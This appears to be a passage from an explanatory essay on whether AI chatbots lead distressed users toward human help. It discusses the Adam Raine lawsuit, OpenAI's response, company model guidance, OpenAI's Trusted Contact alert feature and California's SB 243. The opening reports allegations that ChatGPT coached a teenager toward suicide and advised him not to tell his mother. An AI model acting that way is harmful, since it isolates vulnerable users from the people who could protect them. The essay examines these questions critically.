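The best-known allegation that a chatbot kept someone from human help concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in April 2025. That September, his father said in written testimony to a Senate subcommittee that ChatGPT had spent months coaching Adam towards suicide (Matthew Raine, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, 2025). The family's lawsuit against OpenAI also alleges that ChatGPT advised Adam against telling his mother about his distress.

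OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its November 2025 response to the lawsuit, the company said that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

Neither account is an independent finding. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 119-256* is the official record of what Raine and the other witnesses told the senators, and a hearing does not test evidence as a trial does.

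Both sides' accounts of ChatGPT's replies could be accurate. A chatbot might recommend help 100 times over several months and still, at a crucial moment, advise a teenager not to tell his mother. The number of recommendations would then be weak evidence of whether the chatbot made him more or less likely to tell anyone.

A single case can show that a chatbot is capable of giving a particular reply and that a company's safeguards failed to prevent it, which can be reason enough to change the system. It cannot show how often this happens, and even complete chat logs would not show whether Adam would have gone to his parents without ChatGPT. Similarly, a case in which a chatbot persuaded a teenager to tell a parent would not prove that chatbots generally lead people to human help. Such cases are also less likely to reach a court or a newspaper.

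### What developers say their models should do

OpenAI and Anthropic both say their models should support people's relationships with others. Since October 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, has included a section on respecting users' real-world ties. That section says the models should avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude can give emotional support to someone who relies on it while helping them find other sources of support.

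The constitution also lets users ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they discuss personal struggles, as long as there are no signs of risk. This could spare people like the participant who grew frustrated with repeated referrals to a helpline. But someone who has not mentioned how bad things are could turn off a suggestion they need.

These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models may not always behave that way. They also don't specify how a model should encourage users to contact someone. Ending every reply with a standard sentence about therapists might satisfy the guidance without making anyone more willing to call one.

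OpenAI has gone further with a feature that can contact another person, described in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). An adult user nominates another adult, such as a friend or relative, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring later detects that the user may be discussing self-harm in a way that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, encourages the user to get in touch first, and suggests ways to begin the conversation.

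Trained reviewers then look at the case, which OpenAI aims to have done in under an hour. If they think the danger may be serious, the contact receives a brief message saying that self-harm came up in a concerning way and asking them to check in. The message includes no details or transcript of the conversation. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's could already receive similar alerts.

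Alerting a friend is a bigger change than wording a recommendation better, because someone else learns that something is wrong even if the user tells nobody. In the German trial in general practices, doctors were more likely to bring up depression when they received the patient's result. A friend who receives an alert may likewise ask about something the user would never have mentioned. The suggested opening lines could also serve as a kind of rehearsal by helping users find the words.

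The feature may miss many of the people it could help most. Someone who confides in ChatGPT to avoid worrying others has a reason not to nominate anyone. But asking a friend to be the contact is a small disclosure, and the user can make it well before a crisis. Users who know that an alert may follow might also say less, as soldiers did on the official health form. Because the alerts concern only self-harm, they don't help someone who is lonely or depressed but in no immediate danger.

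OpenAI's announcement gives no figures on whether the feature leads to more contact between users and the people they nominate. The company could find out by inviting a random half of users to set it up and later asking both halves whether they had told anyone about their distress. Counting alerts would not be enough, because a friend might not read the alert or know what to say.

Since January 2026, California's SB 243 has required operators of "companion chatbots" to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts that includes referring users to a crisis service. The law defines these chatbots as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. Operators must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many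 crisis referrals they made. The reports will not show how many of the users referred then contacted anyone.
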